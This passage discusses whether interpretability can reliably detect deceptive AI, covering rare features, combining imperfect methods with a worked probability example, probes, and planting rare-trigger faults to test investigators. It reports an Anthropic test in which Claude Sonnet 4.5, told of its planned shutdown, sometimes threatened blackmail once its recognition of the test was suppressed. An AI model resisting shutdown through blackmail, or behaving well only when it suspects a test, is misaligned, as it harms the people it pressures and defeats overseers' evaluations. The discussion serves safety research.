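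Whether understanding "most" of a model includes its rare patterns depends on what is counted. In the Zipf example, a method that explained the 10,000 most common patterns would explain most of what the model does but miss 99% of its patterns. Similarly, a method could meet Anthropic's goal for the problems that users usually encounter and still offer little protection against rarer ones.

Olah was optimistic about the technical problems, partly because researchers can work on several at once. He was less sure about features too rare for any practical dictionary to include, and he suggested studying them indirectly. For example, researchers might learn how a model generally stores and retrieves memorised facts without being able to list them.

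Nanda is more doubtful. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), a post written in a personal capacity, he says he once saw interpretability as the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards for advanced AI. He now thinks that neither interpretability nor testing a model's behaviour will be reliable enough for systems far more intelligent than people, unless there are major breakthroughs. His rough standard for high reliability is a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. One reason for his doubt is that it is hard to prove a negative. Investigators who find no mechanism for deception may have missed it, and he questions whether understanding 99% of the model would be enough.

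A reader replied that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood and leave out the rest. In the helpline example, this would remove the regional phrase's effect even if nobody had discovered it. The idea is attractive because it changes the model to fit the explanation, so the explanation doesn't have to cover everything in the original model. But it replaces the model, which goes beyond post-hoc explanation. Another reader objected that existing explanations come nowhere near 99.9%, even for tiny parts of a model, and that the part people believe they understand could still contain something harmful.

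Amodei and Nanda agree that partial understanding is valuable. Amodei writes that progress is "not an all-or-nothing matter", and Nanda recommends combining several imperfect methods that don't share the same weaknesses. A calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain grave fault, and a method would find it 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

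(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 7.2%

If three such methods fail independently and all find nothing, the chance that the model has the fault falls to 3.7%. If all three examine the same texts and none of those texts contains the trigger, the second and third methods add almost no evidence. The 30% must be the chance of finding this particular fault, not a method's average accuracy on ordinary inputs.

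Partial understanding can also show that a reassuring test result was misleading. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never resorted to blackmail. But the Jacobian lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading, and when researchers suppressed these and related concepts, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognizing the test, and the researchers discovered this without a complete account of the model.

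By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had stopped aiming for complete understanding. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda described moving to work that researchers can check on current models, using measurable tasks tied to specific safety goals. One of his examples was research on whether Claude Sonnet recognizes when it is being tested, where the simple method of adjusting the model's activations had worked better than more complex ones. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations.

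A probe can recognize a rare pattern once an investigator has enough examples to train it, but the investigator must already know what to look for. The pragmatic approach could still help with discovery if researchers chose suitable tasks. For example, they might plant a fault in a model that affects 1 message in 10,000, give the model to investigators who don't know the trigger, and measure how often they find the trigger with each method.
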